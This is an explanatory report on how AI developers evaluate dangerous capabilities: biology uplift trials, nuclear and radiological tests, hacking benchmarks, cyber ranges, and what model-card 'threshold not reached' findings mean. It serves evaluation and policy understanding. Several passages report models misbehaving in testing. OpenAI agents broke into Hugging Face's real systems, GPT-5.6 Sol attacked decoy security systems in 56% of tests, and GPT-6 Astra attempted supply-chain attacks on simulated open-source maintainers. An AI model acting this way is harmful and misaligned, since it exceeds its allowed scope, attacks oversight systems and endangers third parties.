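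Two larger studies used models from mid-2025 and came to strikingly different results. One took place on computers, the other in a laboratory.

In the computer study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight benchmarks, including the VCT. Ten people without scientific backgrounds alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and typically did one long task in one of the two conditions. Participants with model access could use several leading models together, and people had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

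Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although that comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting language models, which a typical novice would lack. Even so, the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

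The research group Active Site ran the laboratory study as a randomized trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had no human guidance and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Seventy-seven of them could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

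The main measure was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The result is uncertain because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it is poor evidence that the models gave no help.

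Other measures pointed to some benefit. In the cell-culture task, where participants had to keep cells alive and growing, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Across the four tasks that the researchers broke into smaller steps, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 points.

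Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the study, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it is the best available estimate of the effect's size. On this estimate, those models are unlikely to provide a very large benefit.

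The industry-backed Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The researchers registered their main measure in advance and write that the funders had no authority over the design. Google DeepMind used preliminary results from the trial in its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, although the trial had tested the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Do high scores mean practical help?

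Ho and Berg (2025) raised this question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The usual objection is that a question set tests what people can put into words, while laboratory work also depends on skills such as keeping samples free of contamination or noticing that cells are unhealthy. By the time of the Active Site trial, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT, but participants with access to o3 still rarely finished the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, possibly because a video can show a technique that text only describes.

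The trial supports the objection less clearly than this suggests, though. Experts had expected novices to struggle with cell culture because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, and the models seemed to help most with this task. The models were much less useful when they had to analyze genetic sequences and recommend materials, and they often gave wrong answers. Those errors were failures of explicit knowledge, which newer models could correct even if users' manual skills did not improve.

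Another reply is that the participants didn't get the most out of the models. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although models can analyze photographs of an experiment. The finding by Zhang and colleagues that models often did better alone also supports this. But heavier users in the laboratory trial did no better at cell culture than lighter ones, so more use doesn't seem to be enough by itself. Participants may have needed better training, or enough biology to notice when an answer was wrong.

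A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, warns that trials like this might underestimate real-world capability, because people take time to learn to use a new model and others take months to build tools around it, but still thinks the result should lower estimates of the risk from the models of that time. The result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it. On average, they had expected 27% of people with models and 12% of those without to finish the core tasks.

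Both points seem right. The trial is a good reason not to assume that a fourfold gain on a computer means a fourfold gain in the lab, but it offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026, which follow more than a year of progress since the trial ended. It also covered only novices. Trained biologists already have the manual skills that novices lack, so they might gain more from a model that answers hard questions well. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

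Question sets used to be more useful for ruling out danger, because a model that did worse than experts was unlikely to replace one. Now that models beat experts on most of them, a METR author wants regular trials, perhaps two a year, to check what the scores mean in practice. The main obstacle is time rather than money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, during which four leading models came out. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. OpenAI writes that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change" its conclusion that its models should count as High.

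### Radiological and nuclear tests

Developers publish far less about radiological and nuclear weapons. The report on Gemini 3 Pro covers the findings in a few sentences and doesn't include the number of questions or any scores. Google DeepMind's red teamers found that the model's nuclear answers were generally accurate and detailed enough to act on, but added little to what was already on the web. In the radiological domain, the model mainly saved time. Outside testers rated the model's potential for misuse in the two domains as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades, and thought its answers too incomplete to provide significant uplift.

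Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 devotes about a page to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks combined, and several pages to biology. OpenAI's two cards from 2026 report tests for biological design and laboratory troubleshooting, but no comparable scores for nuclear or radiological help. OpenAI still treats those two areas as a subject for research.

Secrecy is probably a large part of the reason. The people best able to write and grade questions on classified subjects may not be free to publish them, and detailed results could confirm which of a model's answers were correct. Developers also have less reason to prioritize these tests because such weapons are physically difficult to build.

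## How do developers test whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks?

Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers, so testers need substitutes for the real activity less than they do in biology. They can seal a model inside a test environment, give it a target and see whether it gets in. The simplest targets are isolated puzzles. Harder tests use real software with real flaws, and others use simulated company networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack. But testers can't let a model attack a real organization's network, so they have to infer how it would do against a network that people are defending.

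### Hacking puzzles

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge, testers hide a piece of text, the flag, inside a system with a weakness. The model passes if it returns the flag, so grading is automatic. The format comes from contests between human hackers, which gave testers plenty of existing challenges to use. One common set, Cybench, takes its 40 tasks from four such contests.

Models' scores on hacking puzzles have risen quickly. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that has tracked models' hacking skills since 2023, reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that no model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organizations, succeeded 73% of the time. On OpenAI's own puzzles, its models' scores rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November.

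By September 2026 OpenAI had retired those puzzles and CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications with known flaws. These were the tests it had used to decide whether a model was High for cyber, but its models now scored near the maximum on both, so the scores could no longer distinguish between strong models.

This caused some confusion over Mythos Preview. Skeptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that some of the comparisons used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

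A test can also stop measuring improvement well below 100% if some of its tasks are impossible. ExploitGym asks models to turn known flaws into working attacks, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70% of the flaws can be exploited in the default setting. A model that scores 60% may therefore be close to the highest possible score.

Even puzzles that models have not yet mastered test only one skill at a time, on a system deliberately made vulnerable. As with the biology question sets, a low score was therefore better evidence that a model was safe than a high score was that it was dangerous.

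### Flaws in real software

To break into real software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Most of the public tests measure exploit building, probably because it is easier to grade, since a grader can check whether the exploit gives the model control.

ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can exploit 41 flaws, since fixed, in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a version that still has it, along with the patch that repaired it, and must build an exploit. Automatic checks measure progress through 16 steps, the last of which is being able to run any code the attacker chooses, so a model gets credit for completing only some of them.

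Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 completed an average of 11.8 steps when left alone, and 12.6 when the test software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early. It completed every step in 222 of 410 runs (54%). OpenAI's Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

Those two results are closer than they look. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and full marks if any of them succeeds, whereas the 54% is an average over all runs. If all 41 flaws were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 54% success rate would have a 1 − 0.46⁵, or about 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in five tries on any given flaw. The flaws surely differ in difficulty, so the best-of-five figure for Mythos 5.1 would be lower, but much of the gap comes from the scoring. The best-of-five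 score is the better measure for an attacker who can retry in private, while the average is better for one whose first failure would set off an alarm.

Another difficulty is that these flaws are public, so descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. OpenAI saw this on one task, where Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to break in.

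OpenAI therefore built a private version with 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Memory may have inflated the perfect score, but it doesn't fully account for Astra's ability. Google DeepMind (2026) dealt with the same problem by testing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized model, on flaws in Chrome's code that were not yet public.

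Grading gets harder as models get better at improvising. In ExploitGym, which has 869 flaws, agents sometimes break in through a flaw other than the one in the task, so an AI judge checks each success. In Anthropic's runs, the model being tested was also the judge, which is not ideal. OpenAI found that the public grader for another test, SEC-bench Pro, didn't reliably identify which flaw a model had triggered, and added its own AI auditor. These checks make scores more useful for comparing models, but they may be too strict for judging danger, because an attack through an unintended flaw can still do harm.

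Anthropic also runs two tests of its own. In the first, OSS-Fuzz, the model gets a starting point in one of 228 open-source projects, with the latest patches and no hint about where a flaw might be. It gets a little partial credit for crashing the program and full marks for taking control of it. In the second, which Anthropic developed with Mozilla, the model starts from known crashes in Firefox 147 and must turn one into a working exploit.

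| Test | Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Trials in which the model found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full control of the program, from about 830 starting points | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox 147 | Working exploits in 250 trials | 131 | 221 | 245 |

The Firefox test has little room left to measure improvement because the score has reached 98%, though the test leaves out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains a compromised page. On OSS-Fuzz, the best model took full control from only about 2% of the starting points. Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. Anthropic gives no separate scores for Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, because classifiers send that version's cyber requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

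The most realistic software tests have no prepared flaw. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gives them current commercial software and devices along with a goal, such as reading data they shouldn't be able to reach. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra met the goal in 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's findings included previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and an up-to-date mobile phone.

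| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular assigns the levels by prediction, so this suggests that experts are not very good at guessing which challenges will be difficult for a model. That makes a model's progress through the levels a less reliable warning of danger.

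### The evidence on Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI found much better evidence for the claim about exploiting flaws than for the claim about finding them.

It combined about fifteen tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the index is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend than of the size of its lead. Anthropic's own analyses support this. Earlier models could rarely build exploits that let an attacker run any code they choose, but Mythos Preview often could.

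Epoch AI had no unsaturated public test for finding flaws, so it looked at the number of serious flaws on public record across 21 notable organizations. That number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The increase is weaker evidence of a leap in ability than it appears, because Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to the effort, and much more searching will find more flaws even with an older model.

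People who used the model disagree about how capable it is. Mozilla rated it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools. The security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, although recognizing a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase.

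Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms, partly because a model that can build an exploit can check whether a flaw is real. This could still matter a lot, since people have limited time to review the findings.

A fair test would give an old model and a new one the same code and budget. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz results from September come fairly close, and they fit Epoch AI's reading. Three models were within 1.3 percentage points of each other at finding flaws, while the best took full control four times as often as the weakest. However, the comparison doesn't include Mythos Preview or the models before it. All three models may stop near 80% because the remaining targets contain no flaws a model could find.

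### Simulated networks

Attackers who want to take over a company have to move from one machine to the next, often through dozens of steps. Testers imitate this with a cyber range, a simulated network where they give the model a goal and it has to work out the steps itself.

The AI Security Institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network with a 32-step path to full takeover. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. It reports how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average, because the average shows partial progress when most attempts fail. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models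 in UK cyber evaluation*.

A second range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but the model got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the test showed little about its skill with industrial ones. Epoch AI notes that the stronger version released in April later finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

In one respect, these results understate what the models can do. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker with more money could let it run longer.

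Irregular has a similar test, CyScenarioBench, and Epoch AI confirmed that its scores can be compared between companies. Neither Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, nor Meta's Muse Spark completed any scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Astra reached 59% in September 2026 and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

### How a range differs from a defended network

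Most of the differences make ranges easier than real targets. The AI Security Institute says its ranges start with the attacker already having access to the network and have no defenders at work. According to the institute's paper, as quoted by a reader in the Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the range ran commercial security software, but the institute had not set it up to block anything. Testers counted the alerts a model triggered but did not subtract them from its score. Ranges also have fewer machines, services and files than a typical company, according to another passage quoted on Hacker News, so a model has less to sort through.

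A working security team might have stopped the attack at step five after seeing one of those alerts. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once the model has access. The institute can't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In Irregular's simpler tests, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws in set tasks. At evasion it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If the evasion test is a fair measure of staying unnoticed, models may have improved least at that skill, which attackers need on real networks but which earns no credit on cyber ranges.

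Ranges are harder than real attacks in one way, because the model works alone. A criminal group could have a skilled person step in whenever the model got stuck. The institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which should make them more realistic. It will probably have to keep rebuilding them as models improve.

Models have sometimes attacked real systems by accident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had weakened those systems for the test, so the incident is also evidence of what the agents could do. OpenAI now uses a version of ExploitGym that runs entirely offline. OpenAI also built decoys around the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without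 its production safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did.

The AI Security Institute's tests of Astra were less reassuring about its conduct. Software security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra tried to attack simulated maintainers of open-source software. An attack on maintainers can spread to everyone who uses their code. Tests like this show what a model will do in a given setting, so they complement the ranges, which show how far a model gets when testers tell it to attack.

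### From scores to expected harm

Capability thresholds refer to harm, which none of these tests measures. Developers use the attack scenarios from their threat modelling to link test results to harm. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum suggests estimating the damage in each scenario and basing the worst cases on disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017.

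In principle, the expected harm from a scenario is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. Suppose 200 groups a year try a certain attack, 1% succeed, and each success causes $50 million in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model doubles both the number of groups and their success rate, the expected harm rises to $400 million. A range score is evidence about the success rate, and only against poorly defended targets. It helps little in estimating how many more people would try, which may be the larger effect if a model makes attacks cheap. Irregular estimated that each success with Astra cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token.

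Defenders also adapt, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives as one reason thresholds for extreme cyber risk are so hard to set. People keep patching old flaws and discovering new ones, and an advanced technique can become routine defensive practice. The same score may therefore indicate more danger when companies patch slowly. Epoch AI expects that wide access to models like Mythos would force companies to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

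Developers compare their evidence with a written description of a dangerous model. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon sets out threat models, then assesses the Critical Capability Level, with separate sections on elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's full ability) and outside testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its separate Frontier Compliance Framework has two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known techniques but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops novel offensive capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and wrote that the model was getting closer to Tier 2. Mythos 5.1 can find flaws in fully patched software, so "novel" in the Tier 2 definition presumably means more than finding an unknown flaw.

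OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and its most direct evidence came from two tests on widely used, well-protected products. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, including an escape from the sandbox. The experts then noticed their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which Astra produced in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

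Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Both findings can be true, because the targets were different and OpenAI gave Astra a long time and many helpers. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, and OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first, which is developing exploits for unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems". But OpenAI's own demonstrations covered only one browser and one operating system, so it had to judge whether Astra could do the same to many systems. It probably made the right call, since the threshold is meant to trigger protections before an attack happens, but a company less willing to delay a release could have decided from the same results that its model fell short.

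## What does it mean when a model card says no threshold was reached?

When a developer reports that a model reached no threshold, testers have looked for dangerous abilities and concluded that the model lacked them or did not have enough of them. Failed tests make an ability less likely but can't rule it out, although a single success can prove that the model has it. The value of the result therefore depends on how hard the testers tried and how close the model came to the threshold.

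### The CBRN and cyber rows for Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google DeepMind covers the two domains in three rows of the card's table. The first row covers the CBRN Tracked Capability Level (TCL), the lower of the two CBRN levels. The company concludes "with reasonable confidence" that the model has not reached this level. The model is strong in some areas of theory but lacks the expert knowledge and practical detail needed to complete "priority harm journeys". A harm journey is the series of steps an attacker would have to complete.

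The second row concerns the CBRN Critical Capability Level (CCL), which Google DeepMind also rules out with reasonable confidence, though the evidence is more worrying. Experts playing the attacker got modestly more from the model than from the web, and some got accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios tested. These results put the model past the alert threshold. The company still places it below the CCL because the average red-teaming scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

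The cyber row contains only the finding that the model reached the alert threshold but not the CCL, and a note that safeguards remain in place. It includes no score or reason for the finding.

The current version of the card links to the longer report that Google DeepMind had at first only promised. The card itself doesn't give the number of experts who took part, their scores or the threshold.

### How a model can be near the higher CBRN level but below the lower one

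The two CBRN rows would be odd if the thresholds were all marks on one scale. Suppose the CCL corresponded to a score of 80 and the alert threshold to 70, and the model scored 72. The TCL, which the model did not reach, would then have to be between 72 and 80. But Google DeepMind introduced the TCLs to catch less extreme risks sooner, and a TCL at, say, 75 would barely do that, because a model would reach the alert threshold first.

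A better explanation is that the thresholds measure different things. An alert threshold only triggers closer study, and Google DeepMind can base it on expert opinion, so worrying answers to a few experts may be enough to cross one. The TCL and the CCL require a judgment about whether attackers with low to medium resources would become dangerous enough with the model's help. A model could give experts worrying answers and still be of little use to those attackers.

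The two rows are still hard to reconcile. According to one, the model lacks the practical detail to complete the priority journeys, but according to the other, some experts twice got usable information for a complete journey. Both can be true if the company used different scenarios for the TCL, or if it means that the model doesn't supply the detail unless an expert draws it out, but the card doesn't make clear whether either explanation is right.

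The need for steering is the better of the two reasons for ruling out the CCL, because someone who doesn't know which details are missing can't ask for them. However, the CCL's definition of attackers could include a trained biologist with very little money, who could do at least some of the steering.

The modest average is a weaker reason. Suppose ten experts score the model's help from 0 to 10. If eight give it a 2 and two give it a 9, the average is 3.4. The average could be the same if all ten give it a 3 or a 4, but then nobody got anywhere near complete help. An average is useful for estimating what share of attackers would succeed, and so the expected harm, but it is not much use for showing that none would. That matters here because the card reports that a subset of the experts did much better than the rest.

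The conclusion about the CCL is plausible, but the one about the TCL is harder to accept on the card's evidence, because the TCL requires less harm and the red-teaming results look closer to meeting it. Readers can't settle the matter without knowing how much harm counts as "significant", a gap the GovAI analyst pointed out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Two scenarios are also few for a domain that covers four kinds of weapon.

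### What may lie behind the cyber row

Google DeepMind had already reached the same verdict in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. It used two sets of hacking challenges. The older set tested single skills, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of its 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This put it over the alert threshold. The newer set simulated whole attacks with several stages, and the model completed none of its 13 challenges. The company took this as confirmation that the model was below the critical capability level (CCL).

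The testers made some cautious scoring choices. They counted a challenge as solved if any one attempt succeeded, and they counted two challenges in which the model had found an unintended shortcut, because experts thought it could probably have solved them without the shortcut.

A score of zero out of 13 does not show how far the model got, however. A model that completes four stages of a five-stage attack and fails at the last scores the same as one that fails at the first. The AI Security Institute therefore also reports how many steps a model completes on its simulated networks. Google DeepMind called the results on the newer set preliminary and gave no measure of partial progress.

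Experts then have to connect the scores to harm. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked one or two specialists per case to estimate what each phase had cost the attackers. It also estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Suppose an attack cost $1 million, of which $400,000 went on building tools and breaking in. A model that halved the cost of those two phases would make the attack 20% cheaper. A finding of "CCL not reached" therefore depends both on the tests and on somebody's judgment about whether such a saving would lead to enough extra attacks to count as severe harm.

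Google's models have been past the cyber alert threshold since Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. More than a year later, Google says none has reached the CCL. The company may have set the alert threshold far below the CCL, or each new model may have come closer to it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but not how much closer it was to the CCL.

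### Four claims that look alike

Google DeepMind reported "CCL not reached" for the CBRN abilities of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its descriptions of those abilities changed a good deal in nine months. It said Gemini 3 Pro gave accurate and "occasionally actionable" information. In February 2026, it wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro could be "highly accurate and actionable" but still did not give complete enough instructions for critical stages. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, some experts got what they needed for every stage. Only Gemini 3.7 Flash crossed the CBRN alert threshold, so its "not reached" result leaves less room for error.

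In other cases the company did not fully test the model. In the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind relied on the results for Gemini 3 Pro, on the grounds that Gemini 3 Flash was "less capable". This inference is reasonable if a model that is weaker in general is also weaker at everything relevant to weapons and hacking. That is usually true when a small model is derived from a larger one, but it isn't guaranteed.

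The inference from an earlier model's tests is weaker in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). The company had fully tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. In July it wrote that Gemini 3.6 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the framework's domains compared with that model, and was therefore also "unlikely to reach any CCLs". It called Gemini 3.1 Pro its most generally capable model at the time. Yet Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher on every benchmark in its own card, including 49% against 12% on DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. The company may have picked benchmarks that suit the newer model, and better software skills don't make a model better at virology. But coding is closely related to hacking, and the company ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash because earlier models had crossed the alert threshold. It reported no additional tests for CBRN.

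Three weeks later, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which is based on Gemini 3.6 Flash, crossed the CBRN alert threshold. The newer model may be substantially more capable, as its higher scores on biology benchmarks suggest. Or Gemini 3.6 Flash may already have been near or past the threshold, but nobody had run the tests that would have shown it. The company's conclusion about the CCL still looks right, since a stronger model in the same line was below it. But the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash contained no finding on the CBRN TCL, which the company introduced in April, two months after it tested Gemini 3.1 Pro.

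In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) drew another inference, this time from Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold for CBRN, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was past the alert thresholds in both domains. An inference from a model near the capability threshold itself needs better evidence, because a smaller improvement would cross it. Google DeepMind wrote that its assessments had found no material improvement in the relevant domains, but mentioned no additional cyber tests like those on Gemini 3.6 Flash.

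The fourth claim is that the company cannot rule out that the model has reached a threshold. Google DeepMind initially found this for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) critical capability level (CCL) in 2025, but further analysis satisfied it that the model was below the level. When the company cannot rule out a CCL, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards accordingly. A lack of good evidence that the model isn't dangerous is enough for it to do this, even without proof that the model is.

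| Claim | Example | Evidence behind it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, and below the alert threshold | Gemini 3.1 Pro, CBRN | Full evaluation | The tests may have missed something |
| Tested, past the alert threshold, but below the CCL | Gemini 3.7 Flash, CBRN and cyber | Full evaluation and closer expert judgment | A small error could change the result |
| Inferred to be below | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.6 Flash and 3.8 Flash | Another model's results and a comparison of the two | A gain in one domain may go unnoticed |
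| Not ruled out | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at first, CBRN | Evidence too weak to exclude the CCL | The model may turn out to be well below it |

The tested model may differ slightly from the one people use. Google DeepMind and the outside testers ran the full CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind then ran a limited set on the final version to check that nothing important had changed.

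Comparisons over time also need care, because developers can change how they set thresholds. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the CBRN alert threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro, a later model with better scores on some biology questions, did not. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in between, so the later result partly reflects a different way of setting the threshold. The company describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm.

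### What follows under the framework

Gemini 3.7 Flash reached no TCL or CCL, so its inherent risk counts as acceptable under Google DeepMind's framework. The company therefore doesn't have to produce a residual risk assessment or a safety case for the model.

The company can still add safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, as it did here, but the framework did not require evidence that they work well enough to offset a dangerous capability.

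A lot therefore depends on the finding that a model has not reached a threshold. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, says that the company would not launch a model at a CCL without appropriate mitigations, and that no model had reached that point. This commitment takes effect only once the company itself decides that a model is at the CCL.

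### What does not follow

A model can give some uplift without reaching a threshold. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash gave experts a modest uplift in CBRN. A developer that reports no threshold reached is claiming that the uplift is too small, or too hard for the relevant attackers to obtain, to cause the amount of harm described in the threshold definitions.

A model that reached no threshold may still be unsafe, because the framework covers only significant and severe harm from a few sources. A model could help with a crime that hurts a handful of people without approaching either CBRN level. The company deals with lesser harms through other policies.

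A model that is below a threshold at release may also cross it later, as people build software that lets it search, run code, check its own work or divide a job among many copies. Google DeepMind tries to anticipate this by testing models with the kind of extra tools and computing power that others are likely to use, but it can only include tools it knows about or can guess at.

Specializing a model can also increase its capability. Android Authority reports that the restricted model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber succeeded 71% of the time in a test of finding flaws in real software, compared with 58.9% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Some of that gain may come from the newer generation rather than from specialization. Either way, a finding about the general-purpose model doesn't automatically apply to a version adapted for hacking.

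### Small samples

Even if testers do everything else right, they can make only a limited number of attempts. If a model's true chance of success on a task is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest success rate consistent with n straight failures is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the value of p that makes this chance 5%.

The table below illustrates this formula and does not report any developer's results. The last column gives the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts if the true rate were that high.

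| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 14% | Over 99% |
| 75 | About 4% | About 98% |
| 300 | About 1% | About 63% |

Twenty failures are therefore compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in seven. Three hundred failures are much better evidence, but they are still compatible with a success rate of 1%, which could be enough for an attacker who can easily try again without being noticed. That rate would matter much less to an attacker who has to spend weeks in a laboratory on each attempt.

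Google DeepMind reports giving Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts per challenge in its hacking tests. If the model also got 75 attempts at each of the 13 harder challenges, its true success rate on any one of them could have been as high as about 4%. The company has given many of its newer models more attempts in order to detect such rare successes.

The number of challenges matters too. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, then by the same formula the model could be capable of up to about 21% of all such attacks. But the company chose them to cover seven typical patterns of attack. This gives better coverage than a random sample would, but it also means there is no proper way to calculate how many attacks the tests missed.

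The sample in CBRN red teaming consists mostly of experts, who differ in what they know and how they ask questions. Testers cannot repeat the exercise 300 times with each expert, so "reasonable confidence" is a judgment, not a statistical confidence level.

### Weak elicitation

More attempts don't help if every attempt has the same fault. A model that lacks a tool it needs may fail 300 times and then succeed as soon as someone supplies the tool. The calculation above would put its success rate below 1%, which would be correct for the setup the testers used but far too low for one that included the tool.

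Testers know this and keep improving their setups. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind added a custom web search tool, a tool for reading long files on Linux and a way to run Python on Windows. It also let the model take more steps. The company acknowledges that, because of these changes, the model's scores are not strictly comparable with those of older models. Some of the rise from 6 to 11 hard challenges may therefore be due to better testing, and the older models could have been somewhat more capable than their scores suggested.

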